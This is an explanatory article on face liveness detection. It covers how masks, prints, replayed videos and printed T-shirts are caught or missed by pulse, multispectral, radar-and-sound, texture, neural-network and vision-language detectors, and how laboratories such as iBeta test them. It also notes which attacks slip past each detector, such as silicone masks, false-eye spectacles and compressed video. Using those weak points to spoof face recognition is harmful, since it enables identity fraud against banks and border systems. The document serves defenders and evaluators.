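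A worn mask passes both checks because it has a nose of the right length and the wearer can blink through the eyeholes. The silicone masks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used had an adhesive inner surface to hold them in place, and Chen and colleagues note that realistic masks move with the wearer. This conclusion is based on how the masks are built, not on a measured pass rate.

Facial expressions are harder to copy. Most masks are too stiff to reproduce expressions and mouth movements well, according to *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes detectors that use optical flow, an estimate of how each small patch of the picture moves from one frame to the next. On a living face, a smile moves the cheeks, lips and eyelids by different amounts.

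George and colleagues cite a result for one such detector on the 3DMAD masks. The detector would give a randomly chosen genuine video a better score than a randomly chosen attack 99.99% of the time. But those masks are hard resin and cannot smile, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on soft silicone.

### The pulse in ordinary video

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, and blood absorbs some of the light that would otherwise return to the camera. The face therefore changes colour very slightly with every beat. People can't see this, but software can recover it from video by a method called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). The processing usually has five steps:

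1. The software finds the face in every frame and follows regions of bare skin, such as the cheeks.
2. It averages the colour of all the pixels in a region, which gives one set of red, green and blue values per frame.
3. It removes slow changes, such as a cloud passing the window, and combines the three colours so as to reduce changes in overall brightness.
4. It calculates how strongly the remaining signal varies at each frequency.
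5. A classifier decides whether the result looks like a pulse.

Averaging is necessary because the signal is weak. Suppose the pulse changes the green value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 255, while random camera noise changes each pixel by about 2. The noise would hide the pulse in a single pixel. Averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of 100, to 0.02, if the noise in each pixel is independent.

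Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second gives 300 samples. The fourth step compares them with waves that complete 1, 2, 3 or more full cycles in those ten seconds:

$$P_k = \Big(\sum_{n=0}^{299} x_n\cos\frac{2\pi k n}{300}\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_{n=0}^{299} x_n\sin\frac{2\pi k n}{300}\Big)^2$$

Here $x_n$ is the signal in frame $n$, and $P_k$ is its strength at $k$ cycles per ten seconds, or $k/10$ hertz (Hz). The resolution is therefore 0.1 Hz, or six beats a minute. A pulse of 72 beats a minute has a frequency of 1.2 Hz, so it produces a peak at $k = 12$. For other values of $k$, the products in the sums largely cancel out. A pulse of 75 beats a minute falls halfway between 1.2 and 1.3 Hz, so it would appear at both.

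A mask covers the skin and hides the colour change, as *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) explains. The signal is then mostly noise, with no consistent peak.

The first pulse-based detectors appeared in 2016. For one by Liu and colleagues, Kowalski cites an equal error rate of 16.2%, about twice that of the simple temperature check on silicone masks, though the two tests used different masks and people. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a later, faster method that needs less than a second of video. One second gives a frequency resolution of only 1 Hz, which is too coarse to identify a pulse, so the method instead checks whether the signals from different parts of the face rise and fall together, as they should if the same heart drives them.

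A more lifelike mask doesn't necessarily produce a better pulse, which is the main advantage of rPPG. *TransRPPG* (2021) compares detectors on 3DMAD and on MARsV2, a collection of more realistic masks. Appearance-based detectors did well on 3DMAD but poorly on MARsV2, while four pulse-based detectors performed consistently on both. The paper's own pulse detector also worked well when trained on MARsV2 and tested on 3DMAD. It did much worse when trained on 3DMAD and tested on MARsV2, which the paper attributes to 3DMAD's small amount of training data, all recorded under one set of conditions.

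Movement, lighting and video compression can all hide the pulse or imitate it. If a person nods once a second, the shading of the face changes at 1 Hz, which is also a plausible heart rate. Compression saves space by discarding small differences in colour, such as those the pulse produces, so a poor video call could make a living person look like a mask.

Replayed videos are hard to detect with rPPG, which measures a pulse from colour changes in the skin, because the person in the recording had a pulse and a screen can reproduce those changes. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* concludes that an early rPPG method could detect photographs and good 3D masks, but generally not replayed videos. It describes a later method that also estimates the shape of the face, so it can reject a screen for being flat.

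A partial mask leaves some living skin in view. Jiang and colleagues describe an early detector that measured the pulse only in the lower half of the face. If a mask ended at the cheekbones, this detector would find the wearer's real pulse in the bare skin below. Checking several regions separately should help, but it might still miss a small false nose. The pulse also comes from the person wearing the mask, so it is not evidence of whose face the camera records.

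### Combining colour, depth, infrared and heat

A copy that defeats one sensor may fail on another. A warmed silicone mask has roughly the right shape and temperature, but it may reflect near-infrared light differently from skin. George and colleagues therefore mainly proposed a network that uses greyscale, depth, near-infrared and thermal images together.

The researchers adapted LightCNN, one of the recognisers that had accepted silicone masks in the 2018 test. Each of the four pictures passes through its own copy of the network, which turns it into 256 numbers. Two small final layers combine all 1,024 numbers into one score for "real" or "attack". The researchers retrained the early layers for the new kinds of picture but left the later ones unchanged, because retraining the whole network on so few recordings made it accept every attack as real.

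With all four kinds of picture, the detector accepted 0.6% of the attacks as genuine and rejected no genuine images, an average error of 0.3%. Without the thermal camera, it accepted 2.07% of the attacks. With greyscale pictures alone, it accepted 65.65%, but George and colleagues did not optimise the network for a single kind of picture. A different network, designed for colour pictures, accepted 17.22% of the attacks on the same data.

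All the remaining errors involved spectacles with paper or artificial eyes, which are a partial disguise. The detector identified every mask, mannequin head, print and screen. No individual mask or print appeared in both training and testing, which makes this result more convincing than one from a random split.

In a further test, they left one type of attack out of training completely:

| Type left out of training | Share of these attacks passed |
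|---|---|
| Prints, screens, paper masks, mannequin heads | 0% |
| Hard masks | 0.63% |
| Silicone masks | 5.04% |
| Spectacles with false eyes | 84.27% |

George and colleagues explain that the false spectacles cover a small area and look much like medical glasses in most of the pictures. They expect the same difficulty with attacks on the lower chin, where genuine users vary because some have beards. The experiment tested only liveness detection, so it doesn't show whether such spectacles could make one person match another.

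The recording conditions were also easier than those in everyday use. Participants sat about 40 cm from the cameras and looked straight at them with a neutral expression. The method needs all four pictures to line up in space and time, so movement between pictures could cause errors.

### Radar and sound

Chen and colleagues, whose masks unlocked phones and tablets, also developed a detector that sends out radio waves at 76 to 81 GHz and sound at 17 to 22 kHz, which is mostly too high for adults to hear. It records the echoes from a face about 20 cm away. The radio echo depends on how the material responds to an electric field, and skin responds differently from silicone partly because it contains water. The sound echo depends on the material's density and stiffness. A mask that has warmed up or moves naturally still has different material properties from skin.

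The difficulty is that the shape of the face affects the echoes much more than the material does. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a pilot study with three people. They trained simple detectors to tell bare faces from masked ones, then tried them on people who had not been in the training data:

| Detector | Accuracy on known users | Accuracy on new users |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 93.25% | 56.55% |
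| Radar only | 96.41% | 62.23% |
| Both, simply combined | 97.92% | 58.40% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so the detectors had mostly learned the shapes of particular faces. More training data might help, but each new participant would need an expensive custom mask.

The method places a radar sensor and a sound sensor side by side, so the shape of the face affects both echoes in a similar way, while the material affects them differently. A network turns each echo into a list of numbers, brings the two lists to the same scale and subtracts one from the other. For example, if the shape of one person's face contributes 10 to both signals, and living skin adds 0.6 to the radar signal and takes 0.3 from the sound signal, the difference is 10.6 − 9.7 = 0.9. For another person, whose face shape contributes 14, the difference is 14.6 − 13.7 = 0.9. In practice the shape cancels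 only approximately.

The detector then compares the result with a "skin anchor", a reference based on clean skin from many people. It converts the similarity $s$, a cosine like the match score in face recognition, into a probability:

$$P(\text{live}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(s-\delta)}}$$

Training sets the boundary $\delta$ and the steepness $a$. With $\delta = 0.6$ and $a = 10$, a similarity of 0.8 gives a probability of 88%, and 0.4 gives 12%. Because the detector compares everything with skin, it doesn't need an example of every material an attacker might use.

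The main test had 14 participants. Chen and colleagues trained the detector on 12 of them and tested it on the other two, then repeated this until everyone had been in a test pair. The detector was right in 93.25% of the trials with these new users. It accepted 4.8% of the mask trials and rejected 8.7% of the genuine ones. Four other detectors, including one that used only camera images, had accuracies between 49.8% and 56.1%. Without the subtraction step, the new detector's accuracy fell to 53.25%.

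The researchers also checked whether subtraction removed the shape of the face. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven people had produced a signal. It was right 79.9% of the time with the part of the signal meant to contain shape, but only 20.5% with the part meant to contain material. Guessing would give 14.3%, so a little information about the person remained in the material part.

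Every attack in the main test used the same custom silicone mask, worn by different people, so the test is good evidence that the detector works for new users but weak evidence that it works against new masks. Accuracy stayed above 92% in additional tests with latex and resin masks, some covered with moist cosmetic sheets. Those tests were easier because half the users had also been in the training data.

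Distance and angle had a moderate effect. Accuracy was at least 91.2% between 15 and 25 cm, and at least 88% with the head turned by up to 35 degrees. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who transmits false radio or sound signals at the sensors, and they acknowledge that sensors from different manufacturers may need separate calibration.

### Cost and availability in phones

Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported that a camera that recorded colour, near-infrared and depth cost about 150 dollars in 2018. George and colleagues used the same model, so the version of their detector without a thermal camera needed only this one device. iPhones with Face ID contain an infrared camera and a dot projector. Many of the phones that Which? unlocked with a printed photo either lack a depth sensor or don't use one effectively for face unlock.

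The small thermal camera in the 2018 test cost about 500 dollars and was designed to attach to a phone. Kowalski puts the price of thermal sensors at several thousand dollars or more, but one of his two cameras was this same model, and it detected attacks about as well as the better one. The short-wave infrared detector needed a specialised camera and a custom-built set of lamps.

Pulse and movement checks need only an ordinary camera. A sound-based detector needs a loudspeaker and microphone, which phones already have. Chen and colleagues say that some new devices also contain compact radar parts, but their own prototype used a separate radar board and a powerful desktop graphics processor.

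Jiang and colleagues consider the cost of extra sensors a major obstacle to their wide use. A bank can't add an infrared camera to its customers' phones, so a check that has to work on every phone can use only colour pictures or video.

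## Can software spot a copy in an ordinary image?

A detector that has only a colour picture must look for traces left by copying. *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Jourabloo and Liu, 2018) lists lost skin detail, distorted colour and shape, reflections, and moiré, the wavy bands that appear when a camera films the fine grid of a screen. Researchers at first designed measurements of these traces by hand, and later trained neural networks to find them.

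### Hand-made texture codes

A common hand-made measurement is the local binary pattern, which describes the texture around one pixel as a number from 0 to 255. It compares the pixel with its eight neighbours. Take this patch of grey values:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 84 | 71 |
| 88 | **80** | 69 |
| 83 | 78 | 74 |

A neighbour counts as 1 if its value is at least 80, the value in the centre, and as 0 otherwise. Clockwise from the top left, the neighbours are 90, 84, 71, 69, 74, 78, 83 and 88, which gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The binary number 11000011 is 128 + 64 + 2 + 1 = 195. If a brighter lamp makes every value 20% higher, the code is still 195, so the measurement tolerates some changes in lighting.

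The program computes a code for every pixel and counts how often each of the 256 codes occurs in each region of the face. Printing changes these counts. For example, a light speck between dots of ink has eight darker neighbours, so its code is 0. Blur removes such fine specks. A simple classifier then learns which sets of counts come from genuine faces and which from attacks.

Jiang and colleagues report results for a detector that uses these codes at several scales. Their main measure is the average of two error rates, the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine users rejected. The detector's average error was 1.92% on the hard resin masks of 3DMAD and 24.0% on HKBU-MARs, a collection that includes more realistic masks. On HiFiMask, a much larger and more varied collection, it was 48.3%, close to the 50% that guessing would give, even though the detector had trained on other videos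 from the same collection.

### Networks trained to detect copies

Yang, Lei and Li (2014), in *Learn Convolutional Neural Network for Face Anti-Spoofing*, describe what they believed to be the first convolutional network for this task. Such a network resembles a face recogniser, but it sorts pictures into "genuine" and "attack" instead of by person. Yang and colleagues hoped that learned features would work on a wider range of attacks than hand-made features did.

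Later researchers trained the network to learn more than a yes-or-no answer. According to *Use of in-the-wild images for anomaly detection in face anti-spoofing* (2020), Atoum and colleagues improved on Yang's results with a two-part network, one part of which estimated a depth map of the face. Liu and colleagues developed this idea further because they thought yes-or-no labels let the network separate real faces from copies by any difference between them, such as the visible edge of a screen. A network that relied on that edge would fail when an attacker kept it out of the picture.

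For each training picture of a living face, they fitted a 3D face model and used it to make a map of 32 by 32 depth values. The nearest point, usually the tip of the nose, has the value 1 and the furthest has 0. For a picture of a print or screen, every value in the target map is 0. Training adjusts the network until its output is close to these maps. A second part of the network examines a sequence of frames and learns to output a pulse signal for living faces and zeros for attacks.

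The final score combines the two outputs:

$$\text{score} = (f_1^2 + f_2^2 + \dots + f_{50}^2) + \lambda\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_{1024}^2)$$

Here the $f$ values are the strengths of the pulse signal at 50 frequencies, the $d$ values are the depth map, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to depth. Suppose the map had only four points. A living face might produce 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, whose squares add up to a depth term of 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 1.46. A print might produce 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, for a depth term of 0.03.

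This map is a prediction from colour alone, unlike the output of a depth sensor. Liu and colleagues call it "pseudo-depth" and use it mainly to focus training on the face itself. Their training targets suit prints and screens, which are flat. But a mask has the depth of a face, and Jiang and colleagues list depth maps among the cues that work on flat copies but not on masks.

DeepPixBiS, a compact detector from 2019, is trained to output a map with 1 at every point for a genuine picture and 0 at every point for an attack. Every patch of the face therefore contributes to training, and the network can learn to detect small local flaws without estimating the face's depth.

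### Learning the dataset instead of the difference

A liveness detector is a pattern matcher. Its training labels record which pictures show attacks but not what makes them attacks. If every attack in a collection came from the same printer and the same tablet, the network can reach a very low error by learning to recognise those two devices. It can also learn the lighting. In 3DMAD, all the mask videos come from a separate recording session, so a detector could score well by learning how the light in that session differed.

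Tests on pictures from the same collection can't reveal this, because the same printer and room appear in the test. Researchers therefore also train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, a benchmark from July 2026, did this with four widely used collections of printed photos and screens. DeepPixBiS had these average errors:

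| Trained on | Tested on MSU-MFSD | Tested on CASIA-FASD | Tested on Replay-Attack | Tested on OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 7.9% | 47.1% | 49.7% | 36.5% |
| CASIA-FASD | 33.7% | 2.0% | 30.7% | 30.2% |
| Replay-Attack | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| OULU-NPU | 46.6% | 38.4% | 45.1% | 3.8% |

The detector trained on Replay-Attack made no errors on new videos from Replay-Attack but was useless on the other three collections. On CASIA-FASD its average error was 61.3%, which is worse than guessing, so it passed attacks about 23 percentage points more often than genuine faces.

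Part of the increase could come from the threshold. A new camera may shift all the scores, so the old threshold no longer falls between genuine faces and attacks. But as long as genuine faces still tend to score higher than attacks, a badly placed threshold can raise the average error to 50% at most. At least for the worst result, which was above 50%, the patterns the detector had learned must have led it to score attacks higher than genuine faces.

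Replay-Attack used a fixed display set-up, which may explain why a detector trained on it learned so little that was useful on other collections. But varied training pictures don't guarantee success. OULU-NPU has pictures from six phone cameras, yet the detector trained on it averaged 43% on the other collections. The detector trained on CASIA-FASD, which includes warped photographs and photographs with parts cut out, averaged 32%.

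The within-dataset figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work for a bank, whose customers use hundreds of phone models in many kinds of light. The bank also can't know which printer or screen an attacker will use.

### Training on several datasets

An obvious remedy is to train on several collections at once. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish two approaches in earlier work. Domain adaptation requires pictures in advance from the place where the detector will operate, and trains the network to give them features similar to those of the original training pictures. Domain generalisation needs only several labelled collections and tries to find what their attacks have in common.

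One form of domain generalisation adds a second network during training, which uses the detector's features to predict which collection a picture came from. Training adjusts the detector so that these predictions fail but it still separates genuine faces from attacks. A feature that only reveals the camera used for one collection helps the second network, so training tends to suppress it. Another form holds back one collection at each step and favours changes to the detector that also work on that collection.

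Both forms can remove only the differences between the training collections. If those collections contain only prints and screens, training gives the network no examples of masks.

### General-purpose vision models

The four collections in the table are small. MSU-MFSD has about 3,200 training pictures and OULU-NPU has 24,000, and many are nearly identical because they were all extracted from videos. General-purpose vision models, often called foundation models, have been trained on far more pictures. CLIP, one of the best known, learned to match pictures with captions using 400 million pairs from the web. It might therefore already respond to the look of paper or a screen in a way that doesn't depend on one laboratory's equipment.

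Lorenz and colleagues tested 24 such models without changing their weights. Each model turned a face picture into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only a final layer, a weighted sum of those numbers, to separate genuine pictures from attacks. For InternViT-6B, the best model within a dataset, they trained about 3,200 weights and left 5.5 billion fixed.

A study from August 2026 went further. Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, also adapted the models themselves by training small corrections to their weights. The two studies used the same four collections, and these are some of their average errors:

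| Detector | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| InternViT-6B, fixed | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| InternViT-6B, adapted | 0.7% | 39.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fixed | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, adapted | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT vision model, fixed | 17.3% | 38.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT vision model, adapted | 0.4% | 19.8% |

General-purpose models transferred better to other datasets than DeepPixBiS, but the best average error there was still close to 20%. If its two error rates were equal, a detector with that average would pass about one attack in five and reject about one genuine customer in five.

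Adaptation lowered the error within a dataset for all three models in the table. It also lowered the error on other datasets for CLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, but raised InternViT-6B's error there from 32.0% to 39.8%. That model apparently learned more about each collection than about attacks in general. With fixed weights, CLIP ViT-B/32, which has about 90 million weights, transferred better than a version of CLIP seven times as large.

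The choice of training data affected models very differently. Replay-Attack had been the worst source for DeepPixBiS, but when Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues adapted LLaVA-NeXT's vision model on it, the model averaged only 3.5% error over all four collections. The same model averaged 21.4% when adapted on the more varied OULU-NPU. A developer could hardly have predicted this, and would need test pictures from the place of use to know which version to choose.

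Lorenz and colleagues trained each detector on a single dataset and describe these figures as a lower bound on what the models can do. They cite Feng and colleagues, who considerably reduced the error on other datasets through further training with artificially altered pictures.

### Asking a language model

Some language models accept pictures, so an operator could ask one whether a face is real. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tried this with 16 openly available models, asking each for a number from 0 (an attack) to 1 (a real person). The best model had an average error of 31.1%, and several were at about 50%. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on CASIA-FASD but 47.3% on Replay-Attack.

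The models had between 2 and 13 billion weights. Larger commercial models may do better, and these results don't show by how much.

The researchers then trained InternVL3-8B on about 55,000 questions and answers about pictures from OULU-NPU, such as whether a picture showed paper or a display. The resulting model, PADLLM, had an average error of 13.6% over the four collections. Its error was 3.2% on OULU-NPU, where it had trained, and 16.2%, 8.3% and 26.6% on the other three, an average of 17.0% for those three. PADLLM can also explain its answers in words, but a plausible explanation isn't evidence that the model reached its decision that way.

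### Language prompts for masks

Neither of the 2026 studies tested three-dimensional masks. Jiang and colleagues did so in 2025 with CLIP, which turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that can be compared. Their detector compares a face picture with one description of real faces and one of masks, and converts the two similarities into a probability:

$$P(\text{mask}) = \frac{e^{c_m/\tau}}{e^{c_m/\tau} + e^{c_r/\tau}}$$

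Here $c_m$ is the cosine between the picture and the mask description, $c_r$ is the cosine between the picture and the real-face description, and $\tau$ is a small number that magnifies the difference between the two cosines. If $c_m = 0.30$, $c_r = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the probability of a mask is about 99.3%.

The wording of the descriptions matters a great deal. When they contained only "a photo of" and a category name, the average error was 18.10% for software trained on HiFiMask and tested on 3DMAD. Jiang and colleagues added facts to the descriptions, such as the usual materials and the presence of pores, from public knowledge databases and earlier research on masks. A filter selects the facts most relevant to each picture. During training, the software also identifies patches that resemble the wrong category, such as pieces of background, and reduces their influence. Together,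 these changes reduced the error to 1.04%.

The detector also did much better than older methods when the masks were new to it:

| Detector | Trained and tested on 3DMAD | Trained on 3DMAD, tested on HKBU-MARs |
|---|---|---|
| Texture codes | 1.92% | 47.70% |
| CDCN++, a convolutional network | 4.20% | 50.30% |
| LeTSrPPG, based on the pulse | 11.80% | 15.70% |
| FASTEN, based on appearance and movement | 1.17% | 11.80% |
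| Language prompts | 0.33% | 2.32% |

The texture codes and the convolutional network failed completely on the more realistic masks. The pulse detector lost little accuracy, as one would expect from a signal that doesn't depend on the mask's appearance, but it was the least accurate of the five on 3DMAD.

The 2.32% error is impressive but uncertain. HKBU-MARs contains only 12 people, and the error varied across the 20 test rounds with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so some rounds must have had much higher errors than the average. The other detectors' figures come from their own papers, not from new side-by-side tests.

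### Which masks are hardest?

Flexible silicone masks are probably the hardest to detect with a colour camera. Jiang and colleagues explain that silicone has a more realistic texture than plastic or resin. 3DMAD contains only hard resin masks, and the masks in HiFiMask are resin, plaster or transparent. The low error rates on these collections are therefore weak evidence of how well software would detect a good silicone mask.

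George and colleagues' detector also missed more silicone masks than hard ones when it had not trained on the type being tested, even though it had infrared and thermal pictures, which a colour camera does not provide.

Cheaper masks can also be a problem if the detector wasn't trained on their material. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues bought 28 elastic nylon masks from a seller on Etsy, each printed with a photograph of a face. The fabric stretches over the wearer's nose and cheeks, which gives the printed face real depth.

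The collection, recorded with an iPhone 11 Pro, has 3,760 pictures of 100 genuine users and 51,218 attack pictures. (The paper's abstract gives 51,281, but its four separate counts add up to 51,218.) In the attacks, 25 people and three mannequins wore the masks over the face or on the back of the head.

Manasa and colleagues tested five recent detectors, each trained on three other collections at a time. The equal error rates ranged from 1.95% to 17.41% when the masks were worn over a person's face, and from 4.43% to 28.40% when they were on the back of a person's head. The researchers think that masks worn over the face were mostly easier to detect because the stretched fabric blurs the print uniformly.

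The weakest detector's results varied so much with the collections it had trained on that their standard deviations were larger than their averages. The best results also somewhat overstate accuracy, because an equal error rate uses a threshold chosen on the test pictures. The experiment tested only liveness detection, so it doesn't show how many of these masks a recogniser would have matched to the person in the photograph.

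### Why mask data are scarce

Anyone with a printer can make a hundred photo attacks in an afternoon. A custom mask costs about 2,000 dollars by the 2026 estimate of Chen and colleagues, so making one for each of the 75 people in HiFiMask would cost 150,000 dollars. Mask makers also need the people whose faces they copy. One vendor's 2026 dataset, for example, uses masks made from plaster casts of its participants' faces.

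Researchers make up for the shortage by filming each mask many times. HiFiMask has 54,600 videos, an average of 728 per person, recorded in six settings with six kinds of lighting and seven cameras. This variety helps a detector work in new rooms and with new cameras, but more videos of the same mask add little information about other masks. The 51,218 nylon pictures likewise show only 28 masks. By comparison, MS1MV2, a collection used to train recognisers, has photographs under about 85,000 identity labels.

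The collections also age. Liu and colleagues complained in 2018 that the cameras and screens used in collections three to five years old were already out of date. The collections they named included CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD, three of the four in the 2026 benchmarks.

In anomaly detection, a detector learns only from genuine faces and rejects whatever looks unusual, so it needs no attack data. This is difficult because beards, scars, make-up and bad cameras make genuine faces look very different from one another, while a good mask may look quite ordinary.

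### Faces printed on T-shirts

A detector that examines only the face can miss an attack that uses a printed T-shirt. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who approaches an automatic border gate wearing a shirt printed with another person's face. A jacket can hide the shirt until the last moment, and the attacker's hands stay free. A hand or an object under the fabric can give the printed face some depth.

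The researchers used 100 shirts with computer-generated faces. Eight people wore them in eight poses, for 1,608 attacks. Three face detection programs found the printed face more than 99% of the time. They usually found the wearer's real face as well, but only about 8% of the time when the wearers covered it with their hands. In an earlier study by the same group, two recognisers accepted about 99% of the shirt faces as the person shown.

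That study also tested five liveness detectors on the shirts. The best, a combination of methods, had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. These detectors received only the cropped face, which looks like any other printed photograph without the rest of the shirt.

The remedy published in April 2026 uses the whole picture. One program draws a box round each person and another round each face. The check then measures how far the top of the lowest face is below the top of the person. Suppose a picture is 720 pixels high and the person's box starts 60 pixels from the top. A real face might start at 90 pixels, a difference of 30, or 0.04 of the picture's height. A face on the chest might start at 400 pixels, a difference of 340, or 0.47 of the height. The check works whether or not the attacker's real face is visible, because it always uses the lowest face.

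On the shirt collection, this method separated all the attacks from 152 genuine presentations by 19 people. Ibsen and colleagues recorded everyone in a bright room against a white wall and chose the best threshold using the same data, so a perfect result elsewhere is less certain. The method also assumes that only one person is in view, which is realistic in a closed border gate but not in a busy station. It would not stop someone who held the shirt in front of their own face. A mask also passes, because it sits where a face should be.

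## How is liveness detection tested, and how well does it do?

Most public evidence on commercial liveness detectors comes from two kinds of test. Vendors hire laboratories to attack their products and announce the result if the product passes, and US government bodies compare many products at once. Both kinds of test report the share of attacks a detector accepts (APCER) and the share of genuine users it rejects (BPCER).

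### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the current edition of the standard, covers how to test a detector and report the results. Laboratories must separately analyse each type of attack, such as silicone masks or photographs shown on a tablet.

An example in the standard shows why. Two systems each face ten types of attack, with 100 attempts per type. The first stops every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, an average of 90%. The second stops 85% of the attacks of every type. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth type will get in every time. The first system is the better choice only if something else stops that type of attack, such as a guard who would notice a mask.

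Liveness results also generalise less well than recognition results. A laboratory testing a recogniser can recruit people who resemble the future users, and a second group like them should give similar error rates. No such representative sample of attacks exists, because attackers can keep inventing new ones. According to ISO/IEC, rates measured with one set of attacks can't be assumed to apply to another, and a second laboratory may get different rates because the results depend heavily on the testers' skill.

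Tests also need genuine users, because a detector that rejected everyone would have an APCER of zero. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) describes a procedure that alternates one genuine presentation with three attacks until each attack type has had 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations, or until time runs out.

The standard distinguishes tests of the liveness detector alone from tests of the full system, which includes the recogniser. In a test of the detector alone, a mask succeeds if the detector accepts it as a living face, even if the mask wouldn't match anyone's template.

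### What each laboratory level allows the attacker

Laboratories grade their tests by how much effort the attacker may put in. iBeta, which is accredited through a NIST programme, uses three levels. It based them on levels A, B and C proposed by the researcher Stephanie Schuckers, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*.

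| Level | What the attacker may use | Time per attack instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic methods that a layman could manage | 8 hours |
| 2 | More knowledge, specialist materials and equipment | 24 hours |
| 3 | Custom-made masks, with lighting and surroundings tailored to the system | Up to 56 hours in one 2026 test |

Higher test levels also allow larger budgets. Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards*, a vendor's blog post, puts the limit at 300 dollars per attack type for Level 2 and says Level 3 has no fixed limit. If that is right, a custom silicone mask at about 2,000 dollars is far over the Level 2 limit, and a Level 2 pass would be weak evidence that a system can detect masks made from a cast of the victim's face.

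Active detectors ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive detectors only analyse the pictures. For Level 3 testing, iBeta had artists make pieces that imitate the movements active systems ask for, its staff say in *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored post in Biometric Update.

Even at Level 1, testers copy the faces of people who cooperate and supply good photographs and videos. Most criminals would not have this help, so in this respect the tests are harder for the detector than many real attacks.

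### Sumsub's Level 3 result

Sumsub, an identity verification company, announced in October 2026 that its liveness check had passed Level 3. Biometric Update's *Sumsub biometric liveness clears iBeta Level 3 PAD testing* describes the test, which ran from 20 August to 17 September. The testers tried three types of attack on two phones, a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and an iPhone 13, making 150 attempts with each type on each phone. The detector stopped all 900 attacks.

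A perfect score in 150 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The chance that all 150 fail is $(1-p)^{150}$, which is 47% if $p$ is 0.5%, 22% if $p$ is 1% and just under 5% if $p$ is 2%. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of $p$ that would give a perfect score only 5% of the time:

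$$(1-p)^{150} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/150} \approx 0.020$$

Zero in 150 attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly this upper limit.

The same calculation for all 900 attempts gives 0.33%, but that is a limit on the average over the six combinations of attack type and phone. The average would still be 0.33% if one attack type succeeded 2% of the time on one phone and never anywhere else, and an attacker would use that combination.

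Even the 2% limit is too optimistic if the testers used the same few masks repeatedly, because such attempts are not independent. In the extreme case, each mask either always passes or always fails, so that repeating it adds no information. If $m$ different masks all fail, the limit on the share of such masks that would work is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/m},$$

which is 26% for ten masks, 45% for five and 95% for a single mask. Real masks are less consistent, since one may pass in some lighting and fail in other lighting, so the truth lies somewhere between these figures and 2%. ISO/IEC makes the same point in general terms, noting that the uncertainty depends on how many copies and how many people the laboratory tests. Biometric Update gives the number of attempts for each attack type but not the number of different masks, and advises buyers to ask which attack types the testers used.

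Other companies have similar results. iBeta's *Yoti PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports 450 failed attacks on an iPhone 16 Pro, and iBeta's *Shufti Pro PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) reports 900 across a Google Pixel 4 and an iPhone 12 Pro, again with 150 attacks of each type on each phone.

Biometric Update's *Yoti’s passive biometric liveness detection first to pass iBeta Level 3* gives the pass mark as 95% of attacks stopped for each type. With 150 attempts, a detector could let seven through and still pass, so a result of zero successful attacks is more useful to a buyer than a pass alone.

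### The limit on rejected genuine users

Level 3 also requires a BPCER of 10% or less. The actual figures for Sumsub, Yoti and Shufti appear only in the final reports. However, Biometric Update's *Shufti biometric PAD clears iBeta Level 3 with 0 errors* says that Shufti has announced a figure of 0%.

Rejecting 10% of genuine users would be a serious problem for a bank. Suppose 100,000 people try to open an account in a month and 100 of them are attackers. A detector that rejects genuine users at that rate and passes 2% of attacks would stop 98 attackers and 9,990 genuine users, so about 99% of the people it rejected would be genuine. The bank would have to let everyone it rejected try again or have staff check them. Retries would give attackers more attempts, and a good mask might convince the staff.

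### Attacks that get no response

The Australian laboratory BixeLab tested Verify, a product of the Indonesian company Vida, at BixeLab's own Level 3. According to Biometric Update's *Vida passes BixeLab’s Level 3 biometric spoof detection test*, the software made no errors with attacks or genuine users. But it gave no response or timed out in 38 of the 125 attacks (30.4%), so only 87 attacks produced a decision.

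These 38 attempts were not security failures, because an attacker who gets no response hasn't got in. But they don't show that the software recognised an attack either. It may have failed to find a face in a miniature head, for example, and an attacker could then change the distance or the light and try again. The published summary doesn't break down the non-responses by attack type, so they could be spread evenly or have come mostly from the masks.

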